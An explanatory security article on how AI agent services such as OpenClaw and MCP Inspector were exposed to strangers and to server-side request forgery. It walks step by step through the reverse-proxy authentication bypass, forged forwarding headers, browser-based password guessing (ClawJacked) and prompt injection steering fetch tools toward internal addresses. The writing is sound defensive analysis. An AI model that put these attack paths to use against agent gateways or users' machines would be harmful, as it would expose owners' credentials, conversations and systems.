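# Exposed gateways and server-side request forgery in AI agent frameworks

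## How an agent service is reached, and what it can reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. The model might read a web page, query a database or run a command, then use the result to choose its next step. Many agents run as network services. A long-running program called the gateway waits for requests from chat apps, browsers or other software and passes them to the agent or to an AI model. The agent also sends requests to tools, to websites and to machines inside its operator's network.

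An agent service can have security faults in both the requests it accepts and the requests it sends. Strangers may be able to reach a gateway that its owner meant for use on one computer only. A stranger may also get the service to send a request to an internal address that the stranger could never contact directly, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Both faults are older than AI agents. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the language model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that is already flawed, rather than creating the flaw itself. Understanding the cases therefore requires some basic networking knowledge.

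### Addresses, ports and binding

A network request goes to an address and a port. The address identifies one of a machine's network interfaces, such as its Wi-Fi card. The port is a number up to 65535 that identifies one program on that machine. Web servers listen for encrypted traffic on port 443, and an agent's gateway listens on a port its developers chose.

Some IP addresses can be reached only from the same machine or network. The table lists the ranges that developers should normally block as destinations, according to *Security Best Practices*, the security guide for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to call outside tools. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address whose first number is 10.

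| Range | IPv4 | IPv6 | Who can connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8, in practice 127.0.0.1 | ::1 | Programs on the same machine |
| Private | 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12 and 10.0.0.0/8 | fc00::/7 | Machines in the same home, office or cloud network |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | Machines on the same network segment |

An internal address is any address in that table.

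A program that listens for network connections binds to an address, which is often set by a single line in a configuration file. If the address is 127.0.0.1, the operating system accepts connections only from the same machine. If it is the wildcard address, 0.0.0.0, the operating system accepts connections through every IPv4 interface, and any computer that can get a packet to one of the machine's addresses can connect to the program.

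Whether the wildcard address exposes a service to the public internet depends on the network around the machine. A home router normally drops unsolicited incoming connections, but a rented cloud server with a public address may have nothing filtering them. Containers give developers a legitimate reason to use the wildcard address. A container is an isolated package with its own virtual network interface, and a service bound to the container's loopback address is unreachable even from the host machine. The developer therefore binds the service to 0.0.0.0, and its exposure depends on how the operator connects the container to outside networks.

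A service bound to loopback rejects connections from other machines but accepts them from other programs on the same computer. A browser can connect to it even while displaying a page from an untrusted website. It can also be reached through a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests and passes them to a service behind it.

### One request, hop by hop

Suppose someone at home asks an agent on a rented server to summarise a web page. The laptop contacts a reverse proxy at the server's public address, and the reverse proxy passes the request to the agent's gateway, which listens on loopback on the same machine. The agent calls a fetch tool, which runs on a second machine in the operator's private network. The fetch tool then contacts the website. With made-up addresses, the receivers see the following:

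| Connection | Address the receiver sees |
|---|---|
| Laptop to reverse proxy | 203.0.113.7, the home router's public address |
| Reverse proxy to gateway | 127.0.0.1 |
| Agent to fetch tool | 10.0.0.5, the agent's machine |
| Fetch tool to public website | 198.51.100.20, the operator's public address |
| Fetch tool to an internal database, if someone sends it there | 10.0.0.8, the fetch tool's machine |

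Each hop is a new connection, so each receiver gets only the address of the last sender. The home router replaces the laptop's private address with its own, and the reverse proxy then replaces the router's address. The gateway therefore cannot use the source address to distinguish a visitor on another continent from a program on its own machine.

A reverse proxy can pass along the visitor's address in a header, a labelled line of text sent with the request, usually X-Forwarded-For. Visitors can write this header too, so the gateway can rely on it only when the request comes from a proxy it knows, and only if that proxy discards or marks off whatever the visitor wrote. If a gateway treats a loopback address as proof that a request comes from its owner, then behind a badly configured proxy it will treat every visitor as the owner, as happened with the personal agent OpenClaw.

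Proxies differ in who picks the destination. The operator of a reverse proxy sets it in advance, while a forward proxy lets the client choose. When an office computer requests a website through a forward proxy, the proxy makes the connection, so the website sees the proxy's address. Companies use forward proxies to record and restrict where their own machines connect. An open proxy forwards requests for anyone. If it is also connected to a private network, anyone on the internet may be able to use it to reach destinations inside that network.

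In the HTTP standard, "gateway" is a synonym for reverse proxy, but in agent software it usually means the service behind the proxy.

### Server-side request forgery

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to a destination the attacker chose, using the server's network access. MDN's reference page for web developers, *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, gives the example of a site that fetches an image from any web address a visitor supplies. The site's server can also reach the company's intranet, so a visitor who supplies an intranet address gets intranet data back unless the server checks the address first.

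The "server" in that definition can also be an MCP client. Model Context Protocol describes an attack in which a hostile MCP server sends the client web addresses during sign-in, and the client fetches them. The risk depends on which machine sends the request and what that machine can reach.

How much an attacker gains depends on whether they can see the reply. In readable SSRF, the attacker sees it and can use the server to browse an internal network almost as an employee would. In blind SSRF, the attacker never sees the reply, but some requests still do damage, such as those that make an internal service delete a record or start a job.

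Blind requests also leak information through timing. In *A10:2021* (2021), OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes an attacker mapping an internal network by how long connections take to succeed or fail. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, used similar timing evidence when testing MCP servers on the public internet. One server that normally answered in 0.3 seconds took 11.9 seconds when the test pointed it at Amazon's internal metadata address. The delay is decent evidence that the server tried to connect, but it does not show that the server obtained any credentials.

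The line between blind and readable SSRF is not sharp. Model Context Protocol warns that pieces of an internal reply can surface in error messages, so a flaw that looks blind may be partly readable. An agent's SSRF flaw will often be readable without any extra effort by the attacker, because fetch tools are designed to return what they find to the model, which then reports it to the user.

### Why the firewall lets it through

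A firewall checks the source, destination and port of each connection against a list of rules. It blocks the attacker's direct connections because they come from an address outside the network. The forged request comes from the server, whose address is inside, and the rules allow the server to connect to the database because it needs the database to work. The firewall can't detect that somebody else chose the destination. A request to loopback doesn't cross the network, so it doesn't pass through a firewall between machines.

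Operators can narrow this gap with egress filtering, which limits where a machine or program may connect. OWASP recommends denying internal traffic by default and allowing only essential connections. That advice is sound but takes work to follow for an agent meant to visit whatever website its user mentions.

Security researchers call a program in the server's position a confused deputy, because someone without the program's legitimate authority can get it to use that authority on their behalf. The name comes from a 1988 essay by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote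 it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and its request to the operating system did not specify whose permission should apply.

SSRF has the same structure, except that the misused privilege is a network position instead of a file permission. In agents, the language model can be a second deputy. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the model itself a confused deputy in some settings where it controls tools, because it turns a stranger's text into a request that the backend trusts. MCP's security guide uses the phrase more narrowly, for a sign-in attack in which an MCP server that relays requests to another company's service lets an attacker exploit consent the user gave earlier.

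### The metadata service and the Capital One breach

The best-known target for SSRF is the metadata service that cloud providers run for the virtual machines they rent out. It is usually reached at the link-local address 169.254.169.254. A program on the machine can request the machine's name, its network settings and, if the operator has assigned the machine a role, temporary credentials for that role, so developers don't have to store passwords on the machine. Amazon's original design answered any plain request for the right page, since only the machine itself could reach the address. SSRF lets an attacker send that request through the machine, and the credentials it returns generally work from elsewhere.

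This is how the bank Capital One lost data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found a misconfigured web application firewall that the bank ran on Amazon's cloud. The firewall was supposed to inspect visitors' requests before passing them on, but she got it to relay requests to the metadata service, which returned credentials for the firewall's role. That role could list and read the bank's storage, and she copied the contents, including about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. Capital One learned of the theft in July from an outsider's tip.

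Amazon told Senator Ron Wyden that it believed the attacker had used SSRF, and that the bank had probably given the role broader permissions than it intended. The forged request did obtain the credentials, but a firewall has little need to read a bank's stored credit applications, and the same flaw would have done far less damage with a narrower role.

In November 2019 Amazon added a second version of its metadata service, IMDSv2, which hands out nothing in a single step:

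1. The program sends a request with the PUT method, which web software normally uses to store something, and states in a header how long it wants access, up to six hours. The service returns a token.
2. The program sends an ordinary request for the data, with the token in another header.

The design works because most SSRF flaws let the attacker control only the web address. The server fetches that address with the ordinary GET method, so the first step fails. An attack through a blind flaw also fails, because the attacker has to read the token to send it back. Amazon also made the service refuse token requests that carry an X-Forwarded-For header, a sign that a proxy has relayed them. By default, the network packets that carry the token expire after one hop, so they do not reach another machine.

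IMDSv2 protects only machines that require it. Amazon kept the one-step version available, and a machine that accepts both is as exposed as before. IMDSv2 also does not help against a flaw that lets the attacker set the request's method and headers and read the replies. This matters for agents because some tools let the caller compose a whole HTTP request.

In 2021 OWASP gave SSRF its own category, in tenth place, in the OWASP Top 10, its periodic list of the most serious risks to web applications. SSRF's average incidence in the test data was fairly low, at 2.72%, but practitioners had ranked it first in a survey, and it scored above average for ease of exploitation and impact. OWASP hoped to fold it into a larger category later, and *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) places it under Broken Access Control, which ranks first. That category covers 40 kinds of weakness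 and its rank reflects all of them, so the move from tenth to first does not measure how common SSRF has become.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many of the programs that make requests for agents are servers for MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to that month's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

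Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the standard's three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a code editor or a chat program. It runs a separate client for each connection to an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools or data. An MCP server can run on the user's laptop or on a company's remote platform.

Location depends largely on the transport, the channel that carries the messages. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ones. With stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine and exchanges lines of text with it directly. The server has no port or binding address for other machines to connect to. With Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent process that listens for web requests and can serve many clients. Padilla notes that such a server on a public cloud platform is open to any computer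 on the internet unless the application itself controls access.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the specification, has three relevant rules for HTTP servers. A server that runs locally *should* bind to 127.0.0.1, not 0.0.0.0. Every server *should* authenticate its callers and *must* check the Origin header, in which a browser names the website whose page sent a request. In standards language, "should" is a strong recommendation and only "must" is an obligation, so a developer with a good enough reason can bind a local server to 0.0.0.0, skip authentication and still claim to follow the standard.

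The advice on binding was also already in the March 2025 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The working draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) claims that the specification contains no mandatory security requirements. This is wrong, because the Origin rule is mandatory. A fairer complaint would be that the two rules that matter most for exposure are optional.

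A tool call is a short message containing a tool's name, a set of arguments, and information about the client and the protocol version. In the example from the architecture overview, the client calls "weather_current" with the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial", and the server replies with a sentence about the weather. Since the July 2026 release, no opening handshake precedes the call, so a client can call a tool in its first request. Over HTTP, the client also repeats the tool's name in a header, so a reverse proxy can allow or refuse particular tools without reading the message body.

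Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes MCP tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model, rather than the user, normally decides which tool to call and fills in the arguments. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a call, and it requires servers to validate their inputs and control access. Each tool publishes a schema that describes the arguments it expects, but a schema is a weak check on where a request goes. If a fetch tool's schema only requires the "url" argument to be text, the metadata service's address will pass.

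Any text the model reads can also affect what it does. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's, and it can be in a web page or document that the agent opens during ordinary work. Syed concludes that servers must treat every argument as untrusted, even when the call comes from a legitimate host. That seems right, given that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that seven models varied widely in their susceptibility to such attacks.

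An operator can secure only the inbound or only the outbound connections of an agent service. A stdio server that no other machine can contact may still fetch any address planted in a poisoned document, from inside the user's own network. A gateway listening on the wildcard address may connect only to its model provider but still let anyone who can reach it use the owner's account. Assessing a service therefore means establishing both who can reach it and who chooses where it connects.

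## OpenClaw: a reverse proxy makes strangers look local

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. It can manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs, browse the web and exchange messages through apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Discord. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when its owner gives it access to all of these.

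The software engineer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He changed the name on 27 January 2026 at Anthropic's request, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. It was called Moltbot for a few days, and the package has been called OpenClaw since version 2026.1.29, dated 30 January, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The flaw described in this section came to light in the last days before the change from Clawdbot, so code and documentation from that week use that name.

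### What the gateway controls

Clients reach the agent through its gateway, a single process that accepts web requests and WebSocket connections on one port, 18789 by default. WebSocket connections stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. Clawdbot's README shows the agent itself, a command-line program, a web chat page, a macOS app and the owner's phones connecting to the gateway. The gateway also serves the Control UI, a web page for administering the agent.

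Ariel Fogel and Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security read the gateway's source code to see what an intruder would get. In *Caught in the Wild* (2026), they report that a connected client could request the configuration and receive the owner's API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, the gateway's own token and password, and the credentials for the owner's Telegram, Discord and Slack bots. The code had never masked any of these, so they appeared in plain text. Another request returned the full text of the owner's conversations with the agent.

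That design makes some sense for a program with one user, who is entitled to read their own keys. But it meant that an outsider only had to get past the login check to reach every account the agent could use.

In *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (January 2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester and founder of the security firm DVULN, showed that the check was often missing. He found hundreds of control interfaces in real deployments that anyone on the internet could open. A visitor could access credentials and conversation histories and run commands on the owner's behalf, in some cases with root access, which means full control of the machine. O'Reilly blamed misconfiguration and development defaults that owners had never changed.

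In an account quoted by Krebs on Security, O'Reilly wrote that, besides reading data, an attacker could impersonate the owner to their contacts and send stolen data out through the agent's existing integrations, where it would look like normal traffic. The attacker could also change what the owner saw by filtering out messages or rewriting the agent's replies before they appeared on screen.

### How a visitor became the owner

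Take a Clawdbot gateway on a rented server in mid-January 2026. It listens only on 127.0.0.1, but the owner wants to open the Control UI from a phone, so they install nginx, a popular web server that can act as a reverse proxy, and configure it to pass requests for their domain name to the gateway. They have not set a token or password. With made-up addresses, an attack goes like this:

1. A stranger at 203.0.113.7 connects to nginx at the server's public address. The firewall allows this, because the owner needs the same port.
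2. nginx opens a new connection to the gateway. The sender's address on that connection is 127.0.0.1. If the owner has configured nginx to do so, it adds an X-Forwarded-For header containing 203.0.113.7.
3. The gateway checks its list of trusted proxies, a setting named gateway.trustedProxies. The list is empty by default, so the gateway ignores the header.
4. The gateway falls back on the address of the connection, 127.0.0.1, and marks the client as local.
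5. Since the owner has set no token or password, the authentication mode is "none", and the gateway asks for no secret.
6. A new device normally has to wait for the owner's approval, a step called pairing. The gateway approves local devices automatically, so it approves the stranger's.

The stranger now has the owner's access. The binding address did its job throughout, since no outside machine ever connected to the gateway directly.

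The gateway was also right to ignore the header, since the visitor could have written it. But without the header, it had no information about where the request started, so it should have treated the origin as unknown. Instead, it used the proxy's address as the visitor's, and that was the address it trusted most.

The attack also depended on the "none" mode. Before the fixes, the code used whatever authentication mode the owner had set. If the owner had not set one, it fell back to a password if there was one, then a token, and finally "none". The documentation warned that with no authentication set, any program on the machine could connect and change the configuration, but the warning did not cover visitors who arrive through a proxy.

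Fogel and Cohen's claim that proxied connections "bypass auth entirely" without a trustedProxies setting seems too broad. The documentation of the time told owners to set a token if they wanted all WebSocket clients, including local ones, to authenticate, so a gateway with a token should have refused a stranger who lacked it. The setup wizard had also begun to generate tokens by default. The owners in real danger had put a proxy in front of the gateway and had also skipped the wizard, removed the token or installed the software before the wizard began generating them. Even with a token in place, the false "local" label did some harm, because anyone who had obtained the token could pair a device without the owner's approval.

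### The changes of 26 January 2026

O'Reilly wrote the first fix, and Steinberger added some hardening when he merged it. *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026) changed how the gateway decides whether a client is local. The new code checks for X-Forwarded-For or X-Real-IP, a similar header that holds a single address. If either is present and the sender is not on the trusted list, the gateway no longer treats the connection as local. If authentication is also off, it closes the connection with an error that identifies which settings the operator needs to fix.

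The patch came with an automated test that connects from loopback with a header containing 203.0.113.10 and checks that the gateway refuses the connection. The patch also added a warning to the project's security audit command for gateways that listen on loopback and serve the Control UI with an empty trusted list. That is the default configuration, so people without a proxy saw the warning too. The extra warnings were probably justified, since there is no way to tell in advance whether a gateway's owner will add a proxy.

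A second Clawdbot commit, *fix: require gateway auth by default*, addressed the missing password by removing "none" from the fallback order, so a gateway with no settings requires a token. If the owner has not configured one, the gateway exits with an error at startup unless it can use a login through Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices into a private network.

O'Reilly's check only detects proxies that add a forwarding header, and nginx adds X-Forwarded-For only when configured to. Another commit from the same day, *fix: harden gateway auth defaults*, narrowed this gap by checking the Host header, which contains the name of the site the client requested. A program on the same machine normally requests "localhost" or 127.0.0.1. A visitor who comes through a public domain name requests that name, and some proxies pass it on. After this commit, the gateway treats a loopback connection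 with an unfamiliar name in the Host header as remote.

The table shows how the code handles four kinds of connection. In each case, the gateway receives the connection from 127.0.0.1 and has an empty trusted list.

| Connection | Before 26 January | With O'Reilly's check | With the Host check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own program | Local | Local | Local |
| Proxy that adds X-Forwarded-For | Local | Remote | Remote |
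| Proxy that adds no header but keeps the visitor's Host | Local | Local | Remote |
| Proxy that adds no header and rewrites Host to 127.0.0.1 | Local | Local | Local |

A minimal nginx configuration produces the case in the last row. Unless the operator changes the setting, nginx replaces the Host header with the address it forwards to, here 127.0.0.1. The resulting requests look exactly like the owner's, and nothing in the headers distinguishes them.

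Requiring a secret was the most important change, because it doesn't depend on working out where a request came from. The commit that added the Host check also removed the "none" mode.

The "none" mode later came back. *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap and explicit mode none*, which gumadeiras contributed after the project was renamed OpenClaw, lets owners choose "none", but only while the gateway listens on loopback. It also makes the gateway generate and save a token at startup if the owner has set nothing, which is friendlier than exiting with an error. The diff shows that "none" had meanwhile returned to the code as the fallback for an unset mode. This probably let nobody in, since gumadeiras had to add the line that accepts connections in that mode, but it shows how easily a later edit can undo a security default.

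### The same assumption in later advisories

The January commits changed the gateway's main login path. Other parts of the program used separate checks to determine whether a client was local, and security advisories about those checks continued through the spring.

The BlueBubbles webhook was one of these. BlueBubbles is an app that relays iMessage conversations from a Mac to other software, and a webhook is a web address where one program notifies another of events. An OpenClaw owner could protect the webhook with a password, but the code accepted any request from a loopback address without checking the password. Behind nginx, Tailscale or a tunnelling service such as ngrok, it therefore accepted requests from everyone. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an attacker who could reach the proxy could inject arbitrary messages and reactions. Since the agent reads incoming messages,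 this would also be an easy way to deliver a prompt injection. Version 2026.2.12 fixed the flaw.

GitLab lists the severity as 7.5 out of 10, but this score is a poor guide to what the flaw allowed. It is based on a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, while the advisory describes forged messages, which are an integrity problem.

Owners who had filled in trustedProxies, as the January documentation advised, had a different problem. X-Forwarded-For can hold a list of addresses. A proxy that appends to the list puts the address of whoever connected to it at the right-hand end, so the left-most entry is the oldest, and the visitor may have made it up. If the stranger at 203.0.113.7 sends a header that already contains a loopback address, nginx appends 203.0.113.7 and passes on both. A gateway that reads the left-most entry then treats the request as coming from its own machine.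 To find the real visitor, it has to read from the right, skip the trusted proxies and stop at the first address that isn't one of them.

The advisory GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph concerns this use of the left-most value. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), published in March, describes a closely related fault: the gateway could accept forged loopback entries as the client's origin even with trustedProxies configured. This weakened its login decisions and its limits on repeated attempts. In January, O'Reilly and Steinberger's documentation had already warned operators to make the proxy overwrite the header instead of appending to it. That protects operators who follow it, but a common nginx setting appends, and a gateway's security shouldn't depend on its owner knowing the difference.

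The gateway also trusted local requests on its Canvas route (CVE-2026-35634), which serves pages written by the agent. The project now tells owners in its documentation to treat those pages as untrusted content and keep them away from untrusted networks.

Two advisories from May 2026 concern the proxy's identity and the pairing step. In OpenClaw's "trusted-proxy" mode, a reverse proxy logs users in and passes their names to the gateway in a header. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, the owner has to list 127.0.0.1 as trusted. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that every other program on that machine has the same address, so any of them could send the header directly and log in as any user. This reverses the January problem, in which a stranger behind the proxy looked like a local program. Version 2026.5.18 refuses loopback proxies in this mode unless the owner explicitly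 allows them.

An attacker could exploit the pairing flaw only if they could already reach the gateway over a local network or had a shared token. The code used the connection's address and the forwarding headers as evidence that a device was local, without checking one against the other. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817*, an attacker could forge this evidence, skip the owner's approval and receive an administrator's token for their device. That token kept working even if the owner replaced the shared token after a suspected break-in, so the intruder would have stayed connected. Version 2026.5.22 fixed the flaw.

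### Was the default loopback or the wildcard address?

Secondary accounts disagree about whether OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet by default. Coverage made it easy to think so. For example, the security news site BeyondMachines relayed a warning about thousands of agents on cloud servers with "open ports and zero authentication".

The version history shows that the gateway listened on loopback by default in January 2026. Clawdbot's documentation already listed loopback as the default when its developers edited it on 26 January, and the audit code that O'Reilly edited treated an unset address as loopback. Even before the January fixes, the gateway would not start on any other address with authentication off, so an owner who chose the wildcard address without setting a token or password got an error message.

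Given that check, strangers probably reached the passwordless interfaces O'Reilly found through something on the same machine, such as a reverse proxy or a tunnel. A gateway listening on a public address itself could have let them in without a password only if it predated the check or its code had been altered.

The wildcard address appears in the current documentation. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists the following modes for the gateway.bind setting, and the configuration reference that gumadeiras edited adds the exact addresses for "lan" and "tailnet".

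| Mode | Where the gateway listens |
|---|---|
| loopback | 127.0.0.1. This is the default on an ordinary computer or server. |
| auto | 0.0.0.0 in a container. This is the default if the gateway detects a container and the owner has set nothing. |
| lan | 0.0.0.0 |
| tailnet | The machine's address on the owner's Tailscale network |
| custom | An address that the owner supplies |

Both answers are therefore right today, for different installations. The container default existed by May 2026, when a test version of OpenClaw extended it to Fly Machines, small virtual machines that developers rent from a cloud company, according to the release notes. The configuration reference from gumadeiras's change lists loopback as the only default, so the container rule was either added later or undocumented at the time.

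Inside a container, a program that listens only on the loopback address can't be reached even from the host. If it listens on the wildcard address instead, it accepts connections on all of the container's own network interfaces, but not the host's. Other containers on the same network can then connect, and so can any machine with a route to the container's address. Machines on the internet normally can't connect unless the operator publishes the port, which means telling Docker, the most common container software, to forward a port on the host to one in the container. OpenClaw's standard image doesn't publish any ports by itself.

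When an operator publishes the port, Docker makes it available on all of the host's interfaces unless the operator names a host address. Many Linux servers use the firewall tool UFW, whose usual rules apply to traffic addressed to the host's own programs. Docker redirects traffic for a published port to the container, so a separate set of rules for forwarded packets applies instead. An operator can therefore set UFW to block everything except web traffic, see that the gateway's port is not on the list of allowed ports, and still have the port open to the internet.

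OpenClaw's documentation advises operators to put their restrictions in a rule chain named DOCKER-USER, which Linux applies before Docker's own rules accept traffic. IPv6 needs a matching set. The documentation also warns against naming a network interface in the rules, since names vary between hosting companies and a rule with the wrong name silently does nothing. It then recommends scanning the server's public address to see which ports are reachable, and I would trust that scan over reading the rules.

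### What the gateway does now

OpenClaw still will not start on a non-loopback address without authentication. It also rejects blank tokens, the words "undefined" and "null", and the example values in its documentation, which owners may forget to change after copying a sample configuration.

OpenClaw now treats proxies more strictly than it did in January. O'Reilly's patch stopped the gateway from treating an unlisted proxy's visitors as local but still let them try to log in. Today, if a proxy on the same machine adds forwarding headers and is missing from trustedProxies, the gateway rejects its requests on every route that uses the gateway's own login, even if a token or password is configured. Web requests get error 403 with the label "proxy_attribution_required", and WebSocket clients get instructions for fixing the setting. The change will break some owners' working setups, but an error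 they have to fix is safer than the January warning, which they could leave unread in a log file.

Plugin webhooks keep their own password or signature checks and ignore untrusted forwarding headers. OpenClaw advises owners to list only the proxy's own address as trusted and to make the proxy overwrite any forwarding headers the visitor sent.

The gateway's shared token deserves as much care as the machine's administrator password. Anyone who logs in with it through the gateway's web interfaces gets the owner's full permissions, even if they request narrower ones. OpenClaw therefore recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust one another.

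For remote access, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends arrangements that leave the gateway on loopback. One is an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that the owner opens by logging in to the server. Tunnelled requests also reach the gateway from 127.0.0.1, but only people with a login to the server can send them, so the address is better evidence that a request is trustworthy than it is behind nginx. Another is Tailscale Serve, which admits only devices on the owner's private network. For the rare gateway that must be public, the runbook calls for a proxy that checks each user's identity and firewall rules that block every other route to the gateway.

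Under the runbook, an owner who suspects a gateway has been exposed should first return it to loopback and shut off the proxy or tunnel. They should then replace the gateway's token and the credentials of every affected service, and check the logs for unexpected tool calls and configuration changes. Replacing only the gateway's token would leave any stolen API keys and bot tokens working.

Loopback connections still have some privileges. The gateway automatically approves pairing for a client that connects directly from the same machine if the request shows no sign of a proxy. It also never locks out a local program for wrong passwords, so that a misbehaving program can't lock out the owner. Instead, it delays its replies to failed attempts, though according to the documentation, an attacker who can open many loopback connections at once can get around the delay. Web pages in the owner's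 browser can also connect to loopback, but the gateway does limit their failed logins, counting them separately for each website.

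## MCP Inspector and OpenClaw: web pages that reach loopback services

A web page can reach a service on its visitor's computer even if the service is bound to loopback, because the page's scripts run in a browser on that computer.

Some well-known websites have sent requests like this for years. Van Ieperen's *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), a master's thesis on browser security, describes how eBay scanned ports on visitors' computers, apparently to detect remote-control software.

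Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script can freely read replies only from its own origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port as the page it came from. Any other server has to opt in by sending particular headers. But the policy mostly protects replies. If a script sends a plain GET request to another origin, the browser delivers it and withholds the reply unless the server has opted in. Only for less ordinary requests, such as those with a JSON body, does the browser first send a preflight request to check whether the server allows them.

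A web page can therefore attack a loopback service that acts on plain GET requests, even if the page can't read the reply. This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF). It resembles blind SSRF, with the user's browser as the confused deputy.

### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers. The developer works in a web page, and a local proxy connects that page to the MCP server under test. Developers often ran it without thinking about it, because the "mcp dev" command in the official Python quickstart started it automatically.

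To launch MCP servers that use the stdio transport, the proxy had to be able to run programs on the developer's computer. The Inspector's web page sent the proxy the command to run and its arguments, and before version 0.14.1 the proxy did not check who sent the request. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) showed that any website could send the same kind of request while the Inspector was running. The attacker did not need to read the reply, because the command had already run. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

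Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo Security, sent the request to 0.0.0.0. For a listening program this is the wildcard address, but on Linux and macOS a program that connects to it reaches its own machine. Chrome's developers had worked on a scheme called Private Network Access, under which local servers would have to opt in to requests from public websites, but it did not cover requests to 0.0.0.0. Oligo publicised the problem in 2024, and Lumelsky wrote in June 2025 that Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, still had not fixed it.

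The address was only one way to reach the flaw, though. Lumelsky also made the attack work through DNS rebinding, explained below, and the proxy would have run the command however the request arrived.

MCP Inspector 0.14.1 added a session token and an origin check. The proxy now requires the token by default, and a page on another website cannot obtain it. The proxy also reads the browser's Origin header and rejects requests from websites that are not on its allowlist.

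The origin check leaves a small gap in the defense against browser attacks, although Lumelsky writes that it blocks them completely. Browsers omit the Origin header from some simple requests, such as those that load an image, and servers that also work with non-browser clients often accept requests without one. The token covers that gap. It also protects the Inspectors that Lumelsky found exposed to the internet, where an attacker can connect with their own software and set any Origin header.

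Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April 2025, but Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. It is dated 13 June, about eleven weeks after the March report.

### ClawJacked: guessing OpenClaw's password from a web page

In February 2026, researchers at Oasis Security found that a web page could log in to the OpenClaw gateway running on a visitor's computer. The flaw is now known as ClawJacked, the name Paganini (2026) used in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*.

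The attack used a WebSocket. A WebSocket connection begins as a web request, but the browser sends no preflight and does not wait for the server to opt in. It includes the Origin header and leaves the decision to the server. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, explains how the attack went from there:

1. The owner opens a hostile page, and its script opens a WebSocket to the gateway on 127.0.0.1. At the time, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox installations allowed this without a prompt.
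2. The script tells the gateway that it is OpenClaw's command-line program. The gateway checked the Origin header only for clients that identified themselves as the Control UI or web chat, so it ignores the hostile website's name.
3. The script guesses passwords. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and then locked the client out for five minutes, but it exempted loopback addresses and didn't even record their failures.
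4. When a guess succeeds, the gateway sees that the connection comes from 127.0.0.1 and approves the script's "device" without asking the owner.

The exemptions all assumed that a loopback connection comes from the owner, as January's reverse-proxy flaw had. Each exemption makes sense by itself, since a command-line program doesn't send an Origin header and a faulty local script shouldn't be able to lock the owner out. The January fixes didn't help, because a browser on the same machine adds no forwarding headers and the web page's script had used the actual address, 127.0.0.1.

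In Luz's lab tests, the script made more than 300 guesses a second. At that speed, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute, and a list of 100,000 takes roughly five minutes. At ten guesses a minute, the shorter list would have taken almost 17 hours, and the owner would have had to keep the page open throughout.

Any website could take full control of a developer's OpenClaw agent, but only if the owner had chosen a guessable password, a condition that Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) omits when it introduces the flaw. The gateway also accepted long random tokens, which OpenClaw's setup wizard generated by default, and an attacker making 300 guesses a second would have no realistic chance of guessing one.

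If the owner's password was weak, the attacker could get administrator access, read conversations, give the agent instructions, schedule jobs and send commands to the owner's other connected devices. The gateway had begun to mask API keys and other secrets in its configuration, which it had not done when Fogel and Cohen read the code. Oasis Security demonstrated only guessing the password and exchanging messages with the agent. Whether this amounts to taking over the whole workstation, as the company claims, depends on what the owner lets the agent do, and many owners let it do a great deal.

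OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. Oasis Security gives the fixed version as 2026.2.25, while Paganini gives 2026.2.26. Oasis Security dealt with the developers directly, so its number is probably right.

The table compares the gateway that Luz attacked with the behaviour that OpenClaw now documents.

| | February 2026, before the fix | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
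| Wrong passwords from a web page | No limit | Limited, with a separate count for each website |
| Wrong passwords from a local program | No limit | Growing delays, but no lockout |
| New device connecting directly over loopback | Approved automatically | Approved automatically |
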